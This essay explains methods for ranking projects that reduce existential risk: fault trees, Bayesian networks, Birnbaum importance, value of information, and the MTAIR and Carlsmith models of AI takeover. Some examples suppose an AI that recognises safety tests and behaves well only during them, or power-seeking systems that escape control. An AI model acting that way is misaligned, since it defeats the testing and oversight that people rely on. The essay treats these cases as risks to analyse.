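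An analyst who has no event data to fit can still draw arrows between causes and risks, mark each arrow as positive or negative, and rank the nodes by how many arrows they have. Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Parameter Interaction Network Model*, last edited in December 2025, does this for 22 quantities that affect AI safety. Each node's net score is its outgoing influence, a count of outgoing arrows weighted by strength, minus its incoming influence, which is scored similarly. "Epistemic health", roughly a society's ability to establish and share facts, ranks first with 8 − 3 = +5, and institutional quality ranks second with 7 − 4 = +3.

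The scores are hard to check. The page's main table contains only 14 arrows, and just one starts at epistemic health. Its list of feedback loops adds one more. The page cites no sources, and its limitations section describes the strengths as order-of-magnitude guesses.

Subtracting the incoming arrows is also a mistake if the aim is to measure leverage. The effect of improving institutions depends on what institutions affect, and other influences on institutions don't reduce it. In the matrix formula, incoming arrows matter only if they are part of a loop, where they can make the effect larger.

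The 14 arrows can be put through the matrix method with invented weights of 0.5 for a strong arrow and 0.3 for a medium one. Take the effect on how well safety keeps pace with AI capabilities. Epistemic health reaches this node through trust, institutions, regulation and the intensity of the race between AI developers, which makes five arrows:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.011

"Alignment robustness", or how reliably AI systems do what people intend, has a direct arrow of 0.5, an effect about 44 times as large, but its net score on the page is −2.

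A node with many arrows can have a small effect if its paths are long, or if its arrows cancel out or lead nowhere. In this invented example, public attention to AI has five outgoing arrows, and all the weights are elasticities.

| Attention increases | Weight of that arrow | Weight of the arrow from there to AI risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Safety culture at AI companies | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
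| Safety research | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Investment in AI | 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.045 |
| News coverage | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | | −0.015 |

Independent audits of AI companies have a single arrow, which goes to AI risk with a weight of −0.1. When arrows are weighted by strength, attention has 12 times as much outgoing influence as audits. But if the AI risk is 10%, a 1% increase in attention lowers it by only 0.15 basis points, while a 1% increase in audits lowers it by 1 basis point.

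The ranking by leverage also depends on cost. If 1% more auditing costs $5 million and 1% more attention costs $500,000, audits remove 0.2 basis points of risk per $1 million and attention removes 0.3. Attention then ranks first because it costs less, even though 1% more auditing removes more risk.

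## Probabilistic causal graphs and measures of importance

A graph that assigns probabilities to events can represent causes that work only in combination, which a linear network cannot. Such a graph usually begins as a drawing without numbers.

MichaelA, JustinShovelain and David_Kristoffersson (2020), in *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, drew such a graph for the research group Convergence Analysis. On its main path, someone develops hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, people are harmed, civilisation collapses, and the collapse leads to existential catastrophe. Three shortcuts skip some of these steps. The developers may use the information themselves, the research may cause an accident, or the harm may be severe enough to end humanity without a collapse first. The diagram also shows where interventions act on the path: publication norms on the spread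 of information, laboratory safety on accidents, and seed banks on recovery after a collapse.

The shortcuts show that work on one step may not be enough, and adding probabilities shows the most that such work could achieve. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster through a research accident, 1% through its developers, and 3% through other people who obtain the information. Perfect control over publication would remove only the last 3%, which is half of the total. Suppose also that a disaster has a 1% chance of killing everyone directly and a 10% chance of causing a collapse, from which humanity fails to recover one time in five. The chance of an existential catastrophe after a disaster is 1% + 10% × 20% = 3%, and seed banks could remove at most two-thirds of it, by preventing failed recoveries.

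MichaelA and colleagues did not design their diagrams for calculations like these, or to represent feedback loops and interactions between risks. Engineers have used probabilistic graphs for decades.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of events that would cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. That study also used event trees, which start with an initial fault and branch forwards as each safety system works or fails.

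Gates join the events in a fault tree. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, p1 × p2 × p3 × …, and an OR gate combines them in the same way as independent risks combine into a total risk, 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Six conditions must all hold:

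- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone builds an AI that can start the process
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many were too uncertain. If each of the six conditions for catastrophe had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.7^6, or about 12%. Halving any one of these probabilities would halve the total, so a funder could choose the one that is cheapest to halve. At an OR gate, the effect depends on which probability is halved. If two routes to a self-improving AI have independent chances of 10% and 40%, halving the first lowers the total from 46% to 43%, but halving the second lowers it to 28%.

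The tree also has decision nodes for interventions, such as review boards for risky research. Each intervention has a separate arrow to every event it affects, because it may work better on some than on others. The node for encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, and a funder who wanted to estimate its total effect would have to estimate the effect represented by each one.

The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum marked some gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know how different safety measures combine. Suppose the measures built into an AI before launch and those taken while it improves itself each fail 30% of the time, independently. If either kind is enough to keep the AI safe, both must fail, and the chance of failure is 9%. If both kinds are necessary, it is 51%. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each type of gate, and with even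 odds the chance of failure would be 30%. The gates are also easy to confuse. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, then restate this as a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the result.

Once the tree is complete, an analyst can list its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) suggests estimating these first because they are the most direct routes to failure. But a combination of fewer failures isn't necessarily more likely. Two independent failures that each have a 1% chance occur together 0.01% of the time, while five that each have a 50% chance occur together about 3% of the time.

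### Defences that fail together

The AND formula makes layered defences look very strong. Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose all three safeguards rely on testing the AI system, and there is a 5% chance that the system can recognise tests and behave well only during them. In that case all three fail. Otherwise, each fails independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

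5% + 95% × (5.3%)³ = 5.01%

This is about 50 times the estimate that assumes independence. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-cause failure. Measuring each safeguard's failure rate separately would not reveal the problem, because each rate is 10% in both cases.

A shared weakness also changes which project a funder should choose. If failures are independent, a fourth safeguard of the same kind removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. When the model includes the shared weakness, the fourth safeguard lowers the risk by only 0.013 percentage points, while halving the chance of that weakness lowers the risk by 2.5 points.

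*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques, or methods for making AI systems safe, across seven failure modes to examine how much their failures overlap. It points out that combining techniques with identical failure modes would give no more protection than using one of them. MichaelA and colleagues quote advice to put some money into every layer of defence, because returns diminish within each layer. That advice is sound only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

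Failures can also be linked because an adversary learns. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who uses 100 failed attempts to design the next one. A model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Linked failures can be represented with a copula, a function that specifies how variables vary together without changing the distribution of each one. Modelers can use a copula without knowing why the failures coincide. It can therefore improve the estimate of total risk, but it doesn't identify a cause of the failures that a funder could address.

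### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, the shared weakness can be its own node, with an arrow to each safeguard. The network is a graph without cycles, and each node has a probability for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. Fault-tree gates are the special case in which these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Here is an invented five-node network about pandemics this century. An accident or an attack can release a dangerous pathogen, which may then spread worldwide. A catastrophe follows only if the response also fails.

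| Node | Probability | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 20% | 15% or 25% |
| Attack | 25% | 5% or 45% |
| Global spread, after an accident, an attack or both | 50% | 30% or 70% |
| Failed response | 5% | 2% or 8% |
| Catastrophe, if global spread and a failed response coincide | 100% | |

The last column shows the uncertainty in each probability as two equally likely values. Learning one probability gives no information about the others. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. The chance of global spread is therefore 20%, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% × 5%, or 1%, which is 100 basis points.

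An analyst can use the same probabilities in reverse to update the network after an incident or a near miss. If a pathogen did spread worldwide, for example, the chance that there had been an accident would rise from 20% to 50%.

Larger networks need many more probabilities. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations, unless the analyst assumes a simpler rule. Jackson and colleagues list this among the method's main limits, along with the difficulty of getting calibrated estimates from experts. They also warn that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for AI. A failure that nobody has thought of has no node, so the analyst cannot rank it.

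### Bottlenecks and switches

Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For a node v, it is

sum over all pairs s, t of (shortest paths from s to t through v) ÷ (all shortest paths from s to t)

where s and t are nodes other than v. In the example, global spread scores 2, because it lies on the only path from an accident to a catastrophe and the only path from an attack to a catastrophe. The other nodes score 0.

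Betweenness is useful for finding bottlenecks, where one measure could interrupt several routes. It requires no probabilities, so an analyst can calculate it as soon as the graph exists. But it depends heavily on which causes the analyst included. A failed response scores 0 only because the graph includes none of its causes. Adding two, such as staff shortages and supply shortages, would raise its score to 2 even if the risk stayed the same.

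Birnbaum importance measures how much the expected harm changes when a node switches from off to on:

expected harm with the node on − expected harm with the node off

A failed response scores highest, at 2,000 basis points of existential risk. The risk equals the 20% chance of global spread if the response is certain to fail, and zero if it is certain to work. Global spread scores 500 basis points, an attack 200 and an accident about 188.

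These scores are larger than the reduction in risk from eliminating a node. A failed response has a 5% chance of happening, so ruling it out removes 5% × 2,000, or 100 basis points, which is the whole risk. Global spread has a 20% chance, so ruling it out removes 20% × 500, also 100 basis points. Eliminating either node is therefore equally valuable, even though a failed response has four times the Birnbaum importance of global spread.

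The analyst also has to set the node to on or off in the model, because sorting ordinary simulation runs by whether the node happened to be on can give a different answer. Suppose hospitals have an alarm that always sounds during global spread and affects nothing else. Average risk is 500 basis points in runs where the alarm sounds and zero in runs where it doesn't. Sorting the runs would therefore give the alarm an importance of 500 basis points, even though disconnecting it would not reduce the risk.

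### Adding cost and an achievable change

Few projects can switch a node off completely. To get from Birnbaum importance to leverage, a funder needs to know how much a project changes the node's probability and what it costs:

leverage = Birnbaum importance × change in the node's probability ÷ cost

Suppose the funder can choose one of four projects, each costing $100 million. Safer laboratories would cut the chance of an accident by 50%, attack prevention would cut the chance of an attack by 30%, response planning would cut the chance of a failed response by 10%, and earlier detection would cut the chance of global spread by 8%.

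| Node | Betweenness | Birnbaum importance | Change for $100 million | Basis points removed | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0 | 188 | 20% to 10% | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Attack | 0 | 200 | 25% to 17.5% | 15 | 6.6 |
| Global spread | 2 | 500 | 20% to 18.4% | 8 | 0 |
| Failed response | 0 | 2,000 | 5% to 4.5% | 10 | 0 |

Safer laboratories have the most leverage, at 0.19 basis points per $1 million, although an accident has the lowest Birnbaum importance of the four. A funder who picked the project by Birnbaum importance would choose response planning and remove about half as much risk. Birnbaum importance is still useful for deciding where to look for projects, because a small change in the probability of a high-scoring node has a large effect on total risk.

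### Choosing what to study

The last column of the table shows the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. This is how much better the funder's choice would be, on average, if one uncertain quantity were known first:

EVPPI = average reduction when choosing after learning the value − reduction from the best choice now

Without further study, the funder chooses safer laboratories and expects to remove 18.8 basis points. If the chance of an attack is 5%, this is the right choice and removes 23.8 basis points. If the chance is 45%, safer laboratories would remove only 13.8, while attack prevention would remove 27. A funder who knew which chance was correct would remove 25.4 on average, so the EVPPI for the chance of an attack is 25.4 − 18.8 = 6.6 basis points. The EVPPI for the chance of an accident is only 0.9 basis points.

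The probability of a failed response has an EVPPI of zero, even though it is uncertain by a factor of four, because it multiplies the effects of all four projects equally. The same is true of the probability that a release spreads worldwide.

EVPPI therefore depends on which projects are available. Suppose the funder could also spend the $100 million on an AI project that removes 15 basis points. If the chance of a failed response is 2%, safer laboratories remove only 7.5 basis points and the AI project is better. If the chance is 8%, they remove 30 basis points. The EVPPI of a failed response rises from zero to about 3.8 basis points because the funder is now comparing projects across risks.

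Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, converts this kind of gain into a maximum price for research (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). He asks how much a study could cost before the study and the chosen project together remove no more risk per dollar than the best project chosen without it. For the study of attacks, the answer is

$100 million × 25.4 ÷ 18.8 − $100 million = $35 million

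This assumes the funder can find extra money for the study. If the money has to come out of the $100 million, and a smaller project achieves proportionally less, the limit is about $26 million. No real study can provide perfect information, either. A study that identified the right value four times out of five would add 3.2 basis points instead of 6.6.

Barrett's illustration compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile that could feed everyone for a year. The ranking depends on which risks the analysis includes. If it includes only asteroids and comets, asteroid tracking removes about 20 times as much catastrophic risk per dollar as the stockpile. If it also includes nuclear war, the stockpile removes 2.5 times as much per dollar, because food would help after a war too.

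Barrett valued perfect information at $400 million without nuclear war and $2 billion with it. I would not rely on either figure. Without nuclear war, asteroid tracking was the better choice in 99.9% of the 10,000 simulation runs. Research has no value in his formula unless it changes the choice, so the entire $400 million comes from about ten runs.

The formula also averages a ratio over the runs, although its derivation leads to a ratio of averages. In the five-node example, this mistake would raise the value of the study from $35 million to $48 million. With Barrett's inputs and nuclear war included, a rough calculation using the ratio of averages gives a value of more than $200 billion, not $2 billion. Most of that value comes from avoiding a $1.8 trillion stockpile in the one-fifth of cases where it is not the best choice.

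### An automated pipeline

Building a graph with hundreds of nodes by hand takes a lot of expert time. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, tried to automate the work with language models during a weekend hackathon in April 2026. His pipeline has three stages:

1. A language model reads a report and writes out causal chains, each with a source, one to five intermediate events and a harmful outcome.
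2. Software looks for pairs of events with similar labels. One model call proposes a joint label, and a second scores the merger from 0 to 10. The pipeline merges the pair if the score is at least 8 and the merger creates no cycle.
3. A model estimates a low, middle and high probability for each event and a range of harm in dollars for each outcome. A simulation then draws from these ranges and ranks the nodes.

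Marx demonstrated the pipeline on a 2024 policy report about biological threats. The three measures ranked the intermediate events very differently. An undetected first case had the highest betweenness but was not among the top 50 for Birnbaum importance. Declining vaccine effectiveness ranked first on Birnbaum importance, and an uncontrolled first wave of infections ranked first on EVPPI. Contradictory policies between government agencies ranked third on EVPPI but only 42nd on Birnbaum importance.

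This does not show that any of the rankings is right. Marx tested only the scoring of mergers, using 50 pairs of labels that meant the same thing and 50 that did not. At the threshold of 8, the model accepted 74% of the matching pairs and 16% of the others. Those error rates could produce many wrong mergers in a large graph, where most pairs are not duplicates. If one candidate pair in ten is a true duplicate, about two-thirds of the accepted mergers will be wrong. A wrong merger joins unrelated chains, which can create a false bottleneck. Marx found no clear rule for when to stop merging, and betweenness grew as merging continued.

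He did not check the probabilities against data or expert estimates. The pipeline also gives each event a single probability, which applies whenever at least one of its causes is active, so it cannot represent an AND gate. In the five-node example, either global spread or a failed response would then be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the risk would be 24% instead of 1%. Lowering the catastrophe node's probability could bring the total back to 1%, but global spread would then have a higher Birnbaum importance than a failed response, reversing the correct order.

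The rankings also don't measure leverage on existential risk. They measure harm in dollars, so losses to the pork industry rank among the top ten outcomes. The write-up gives no costs for the interventions. Marx describes Birnbaum importance as the harm avoided by switching a node off, but this is true only if the node would otherwise certainly be on.

Marx acknowledges most of the pipeline's weaknesses. He isn't an expert on biological risk, AI wrote nearly all the code, and the same model proposed and scored the mergers. Safety filters repeatedly blocked his prompts, so the graph may leave out risks that the filters blocked. He calls the results preliminary and recommends against basing decisions on the estimates or rankings. The pipeline could still help experts by drafting a list of events for them to correct. To test its rankings, experts could build their own graph from the same report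 and compare which nodes rank highest in each.

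## Argument maps turned into probability models

Much of the writing on existential risk, especially on AI, argues about whether a danger is real. An argument map lays out the claims in such a debate and joins them with arrows showing which support or oppose others. It looks like a causal graph, but its arrows represent reasons for belief, so someone who accepts the claim at the start of an arrow should become more or less confident of the claim at its end.

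An argument map might have an arrow from "many AI researchers are worried" to "AI is dangerous". The arrow is sound because the worry of well-informed people is evidence of danger. But a campaign to reassure the researchers would lower the map's estimate of the danger without making anyone safer.

Some claims matter a great deal to the conclusion but describe things no intervention can change. Debates about AI sometimes depend on how easily evolution produced human intelligence, because the answer suggests how hard intelligence will be to build. Suppose a funder would put the AI risk at 15% if intelligence evolved easily and at 5% if it didn't, and considers both possibilities equally likely. The two estimates differ by 1,000 basis points, five times the Birnbaum importance of an attack in the pandemic example, but no grant can change how intelligence evolved.

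Learning the answer could still improve the funder's choice. If AI research removes risk in proportion to the size of the AI risk, $1 million spent on it removes about 0.22 basis points in the first case and 0.07 in the second, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for sewage testing. A funder choosing now picks sewage testing and expects to remove 0.18 basis points. A funder who knew the answer would pick the better project in each case and expect to remove 0.21. The claim therefore has some value as information (EVPPI) but no leverage.

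### From a map of cruxes to MTAIR

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main disagreements about AI safety. They wanted to show the cruxes, the underlying claims that cause people to disagree. For example, two people might disagree about how dangerous AI is only because they disagree about how suddenly it will improve. The map was an informal diagram without probabilities.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out in 2021 to extend this map and turn it into a quantitative model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), its summary report, covers these modules:

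- analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, such as lessons from human evolution
- the routes and technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence
- how quickly AI would improve after that, and whether it would improve itself
- whether training can produce a system that pursues goals of its own
- how different kinds of safety research would affect the earlier questions
- the ways in which people could lose control

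One chain in the map starts with whether advanced AI will act like an agent with goals. That affects whether it would try to modify itself, which affects how fast it could improve and therefore the chance of a catastrophe.

The team warned that an arrow meant only that information about one node should inform the estimate for another. Some arrows also represented causal links. To calculate leverage, an analyst would have to identify the causal arrows and trace them from the safety research, which is what a funder can pay for.

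In 2021, most of the quantitative work was still a plan. The team intended to collect probabilities from experts, run a Monte Carlo simulation and use it to compare strategies, for example by checking how the value of a research approach would change if computer hardware improved faster. The 2022 report describes software that "can incorporate" such estimates. By then, MTAIR had mapped the claims that needed numbers, but it had not ranked projects by what they achieve per dollar.

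### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

A smaller model followed in 2023. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, also part of MTAIR, takes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and puts it into Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. It has six premises:

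- Building such systems will become possible, by 2070 in Carlsmith's version.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Building systems that don't seek power in harmful ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look useful.
- People will deploy some of the harmful ones anyway, and these will do great damage.
- People will fail to stop them from taking over completely.
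- The takeover will destroy or severely limit humanity's potential.

Each premise gets a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of an existential catastrophe from this kind of AI. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%. Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review his report and supply their own probabilities. The article dates these to August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The reviewers' median result was 9.15%, but their results varied enormously. A few gave no result because they were reluctant to accept the split into six premises.

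The model represents this disagreement as a probability distribution for each premise. It assumes that the reviewers' logits, the logarithms of the odds p/(1 − p), follow a bell curve, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Each distribution matches the median of the reviewers' answers and the variance of their logits. A simulation then draws a probability for each premise and multiplies the six together.

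According to the article, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. These percentages come from a fitted curve, not a count of the actual reviewers. In a later plot, a tenth of the curve is above 15% and its median is below 1%, far lower than the reviewers' median of 9.15%. One likely reason is that the simulation draws each premise's probability independently. It can therefore combine one reviewer's pessimism about takeover with another's optimism about incentives, and a single low draw is enough to make the whole product small.

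Wider uncertainty also lowers the median of a product, even if the mean stays the same. Suppose an argument has two premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as for two premises at 50%. In the Analytica model, adding uncertainty around Carlsmith's numbers lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

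A forum user, Froolow, had argued that this kind of uncertainty makes AI risk lower than people think. The article calls the effect an illusion, which is right for a funder because the expected reduction in risk depends on the mean. Rewording the argument can even reverse the effect. If the same two uncertain conditions were needed for survival instead of catastrophe, the median risk would be 91% and the mean 75%, so adding uncertainty would seem to raise the risk.

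### Outside views and interventions

Users can also combine the six premises with outside views, which judge a prediction by how similar predictions have fared. The article considers five:

- how often more intelligent species have displaced others
- how reliable past warnings of extinction have been
- how likely it is that this century is the most important one
- how accurate futurists have been
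- how often new technologies have transformed society as predicted

The user decides how much each view supports the risk and how much weight to give it. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving the outside views as much weight as the six premises.

Suppose the premises give a risk of 9% and the outside views give 1%. A simple weighted average is 7% if the premises get three times the weight of the outside views, and 5% if the weights are equal. Halving the probability of one premise then lowers the average by about 340 basis points with the 3:1 weights and 225 with equal weights. None of this reduction comes from the outside views, because they contain no steps that a project could change. Giving them more weight lowers the estimated leverage of every project that acts on the premises by the same proportion, so it can move AI projects below pandemic projects but cannot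 change the order of the AI projects.

The article lists estimating the value of policies as one benefit of modelling, but it doesn't compare any interventions. The model's inputs are the premises, the outside views and their weights; they don't include projects or costs. A user can represent a policy by lowering a slider, but has to guess how far.

The article's example of a successful model did compare options. Twenty-two organisations, including oil companies, fishing interests and environmental groups, had long disagreed about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the debate on specific assumptions and choices, 20 of them agreed on one plan, which California wrote into law. That is encouraging, but the dispute was about a known set of platforms, whereas people disagree about whether the AI systems in question will ever exist.

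### Halving one premise, then two

As with the six conditions in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, halving the probability of any one premise halves the risk, and halving the probabilities of two cuts it to a quarter. The calculation is more complicated if the premises are correlated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 50% chance of deploying harmful systems that do great damage and a 40% chance of then failing to stop them. The probabilities of the other four premises multiply to 25%. If the first two are independent, the risk is 50% × 40% × 25%, or 5%.

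Now suppose that both depend on how capable governments are. With weak governments the two chances are 80% and 70%, and with capable ones they are 20% and 10%. If weak and capable governments are equally likely, the averages are still 50% and 40%. But the chance that both things happen is

(80% × 70% + 20% × 10%) ÷ 2 = 29%

instead of 20%, so the risk is 7.25%. The article gives the general rule:

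mean of a product = product of the means + covariance

The covariance here is 9 percentage points. According to the article, the real covariances are probably not zero, but the model treats the estimates as independent.

A funder can choose between two projects that cost the same. A law on deployment would halve the first chance under any government. Civil service reform would cut the chance of weak governments from 50% to 25%, which lowers the two averages to 35% and 25%.

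| | Risk if the analyst assumes independence | Risk with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 5.0% | 7.25% |
| Deployment law (first premise halved) | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Both premises halved | 1.25% | 1.8% |
| Civil service reform | 2.2% | 3.9% |

An analyst who assumes independence would choose the reform, which seems to remove 281 basis points, compared with 250 for the law. With the shared cause included, the law is better, removing 363 basis points compared with 338 for the reform. Asking for the probability of the second premise *given* the first, which is 58%, would correct the baseline to 29% (50% × 58%). But the analyst would also need to know that the reform lowers this 58% to 44%, and the six premises alone don't include that.

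### Does a long argument make the risk look small?

A long list of premises can push the estimate down even when each probability looks reasonable, as with the list of barriers to a ban on superintelligent AI. Suppose each of the six premises deserves 95%, but a cautious analyst gives each 80%. The product is then 26% instead of 74%. People may also forget to condition each probability on the earlier premises, as in the example of the two governments. And the product leaves out any catastrophe in which one of the premises is false. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

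Carlsmith accepted that the worry raises real questions, but he didn't think people should stop splitting up claims, since a single overall guess can hide how many things must go wrong. He had included an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in reversed form. He also pointed out that almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve the last three premises. The premises most likely to be false in a real catastrophe were those about incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

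If Carlsmith was right, the true figure is at most about double his estimate, or 10%. That limit accounts only for the missing cases, not for the possibility that the six probabilities are too low. His range for the estimate ran from 0.1% to 40%.

A forecaster defended the method by saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that going through the steps corrects this. He had used at most four steps, on geopolitical questions where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has this kind of feedback about AI takeover, so his experience only weakly supports using a six-step chain.

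Setting the premises' probabilities too low distorts leverage more than omitting cases outside the argument. If those cases add another 5 points of risk, halving a premise's probability still removes 2.5 points. That is a quarter of the total risk instead of half, but the difference doesn't matter to a funder who measures reductions in basis points. By contrast, halving one premise's probability removes 37 points if each should be 95%, but appears to remove only 13 if the analyst has set each at 80%. Like extra weight on the outside views, setting the probabilities too low makes all projects that act on the argument look worse compared with projects against other risks.

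### Extracting the argument automatically

Turning a long report into a model by hand is slow, and each model covers only one author's view. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a two-stage system that uses language models to do the conversion.

First, a language model writes the argument in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for argument maps. Each claim has a short name and a description. In ordinary ArgDown, claims indented below another claim support it, but Meyer changed the indentation in AMTAIR to show that the lower item causes the upper one.

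In the second stage, the system estimates how likely each claim is, both overall and given the claims below it. It adds these estimates to a file in a format that Meyer calls BayesDown. Software then turns the file into a Bayesian network. A person can check the structure before the system adds any probabilities.

Comparing interventions requires changing links of support into links of cause, and it is easy to make mistakes in this step. Meyer found that early instructions led the language model to mix the two, and later versions told it to extract only causal claims. For example, a paper might cite experiments in which AI systems deceived testers as evidence that they may also deceive their users. If the language model records the experiments as a cause of deception, the network will imply that cancelling them makes AI safer.

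To judge the results, Meyer asked two people to convert a paper on near-term AI and existential risk by hand. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal links but much less on the probabilities, which had a correlation of about 0.6 and differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper said, for instance, that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thought a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes.

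An appendix to the thesis reports that AMTAIR had an F1 score of 0.75–0.80 for structure on well-organised texts. F1 is high only if the system finds most of the correct items and adds few wrong ones. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. Its probabilities were within 15 percentage points of experts' estimates in 70% of cases.

These figures may be unreliable. The appendix doesn't give the number of texts they cover, and the main text leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes the results it "would likely" produce. Language models have also improved since May 2025, so a new test might give better scores. But the two human readers also disagreed about the numbers, which suggests that part of the problem is in the texts and can't be fixed by a better model.

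An error of 15 percentage points can change how projects rank. If the true probability of a premise is 20%, the extracted probability could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, a sevenfold range. Because the probabilities in a chain of premises are multiplied, the estimated leverage of a project that acts on another premise would vary by the same factor.

Meyer also sketches how the network could evaluate a policy. In the example, companies have a 70% chance of deploying a misaligned system, and a mandatory safety certificate lowers this to 10–20%. The existential risk falls from 5% to about 1.2%, or by 380 basis points. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that certification would be 80–90% effective, an estimate based on regulation in other fields. (Taken literally, that effectiveness would lower 70% to 7–14%.) The example includes no cost, so it doesn't give the policy's leverage.

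*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a later system, a 13-stage pipeline that turns research papers into yes-or-no forecasting questions with probabilities. It selects questions partly with an adapted version of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Unlike a node that says alignment is difficult, a forecast of whether a law will pass by 2028 can be scored once the outcome is known.

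### Conditional trees

The answers to most near-term forecasting questions provide little information about extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find the more informative ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks from the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk.

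The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The participants also considered events that could happen sooner and how each would change their answer.

One simple measure of how informative a question is would be the average change in the forecast once the answer is known. In an invented example, a forecaster gives the ultimate question a 5% probability.

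| Event | Chance it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests miss a power-seeking system before its release | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.2 points |
| AI companies automate most of their research | 50% | 6% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| An AI disaster kills a million people | 1% | 60% | 4.4% | 1.1 points |

The best question is one whose answer is uncertain and would change the forecast substantially. The disaster would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster would learn little on average by asking about it. Automated research has a 50% chance of happening, but learning whether it happens would barely change the forecast.

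According to Meyer, the study found that questions from the trees had nine times the information value of standard questions from forecasting platforms. That is a large gain, but platforms do not choose most of their questions for what they reveal about extinction. The measure also depends on how people expect to change their minds. Nobody can test whether those changes would be correct until the ultimate question resolves, and if the answer is yes, few people would survive to check.

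Anyone can now forecast the most informative questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its *Conditional Trees* series (2024) includes the ultimate question, about extinction, and four nearer-term indicators. For each indicator, forecasters can estimate how likely extinction would be if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

The same format can locate the crux of a disagreement between two people. As *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains, one can ask people many conditional questions about the same outcome and compare which conditions matter most to each person. People can also put their own probabilities into another person's breakdown of the problem. If the result is close to their earlier overall forecast, the breakdown probably covers what matters to them, and their dispute with its author is about the numbers. If it is far off, they may be considering something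 the breakdown leaves out.

A funder would choose questions differently from someone who only wants a better forecast. Finding out whether a project's safety method works might barely change the forecast of AI risk but still determine whether the project gets funded. The size of the risk doesn't affect the choice between two projects that each cut it by a fixed fraction.

Conditional forecasts also represent reasons for belief, like the arrows in an argument map. In the table, a disaster that kills a million people raises the forecast from 5% to 60% because it would show that AI is more dangerous than the forecaster thought. Preventing that disaster would save a million lives, but it would not lower the risk of extinction from 60% to 4.4%. It might even raise the risk if the shock would have led governments to act.

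## Ranking projects by expert scores and comparisons

Building a probability model for every application takes more time than most funders have, so they often use a rubric instead. Experts score each project on a fixed list of criteria, and a formula turns the scores into a ranking. Experts can score dozens of projects in a day, but the ranking tracks leverage only if the scores measure what determines leverage and the formula combines them correctly.

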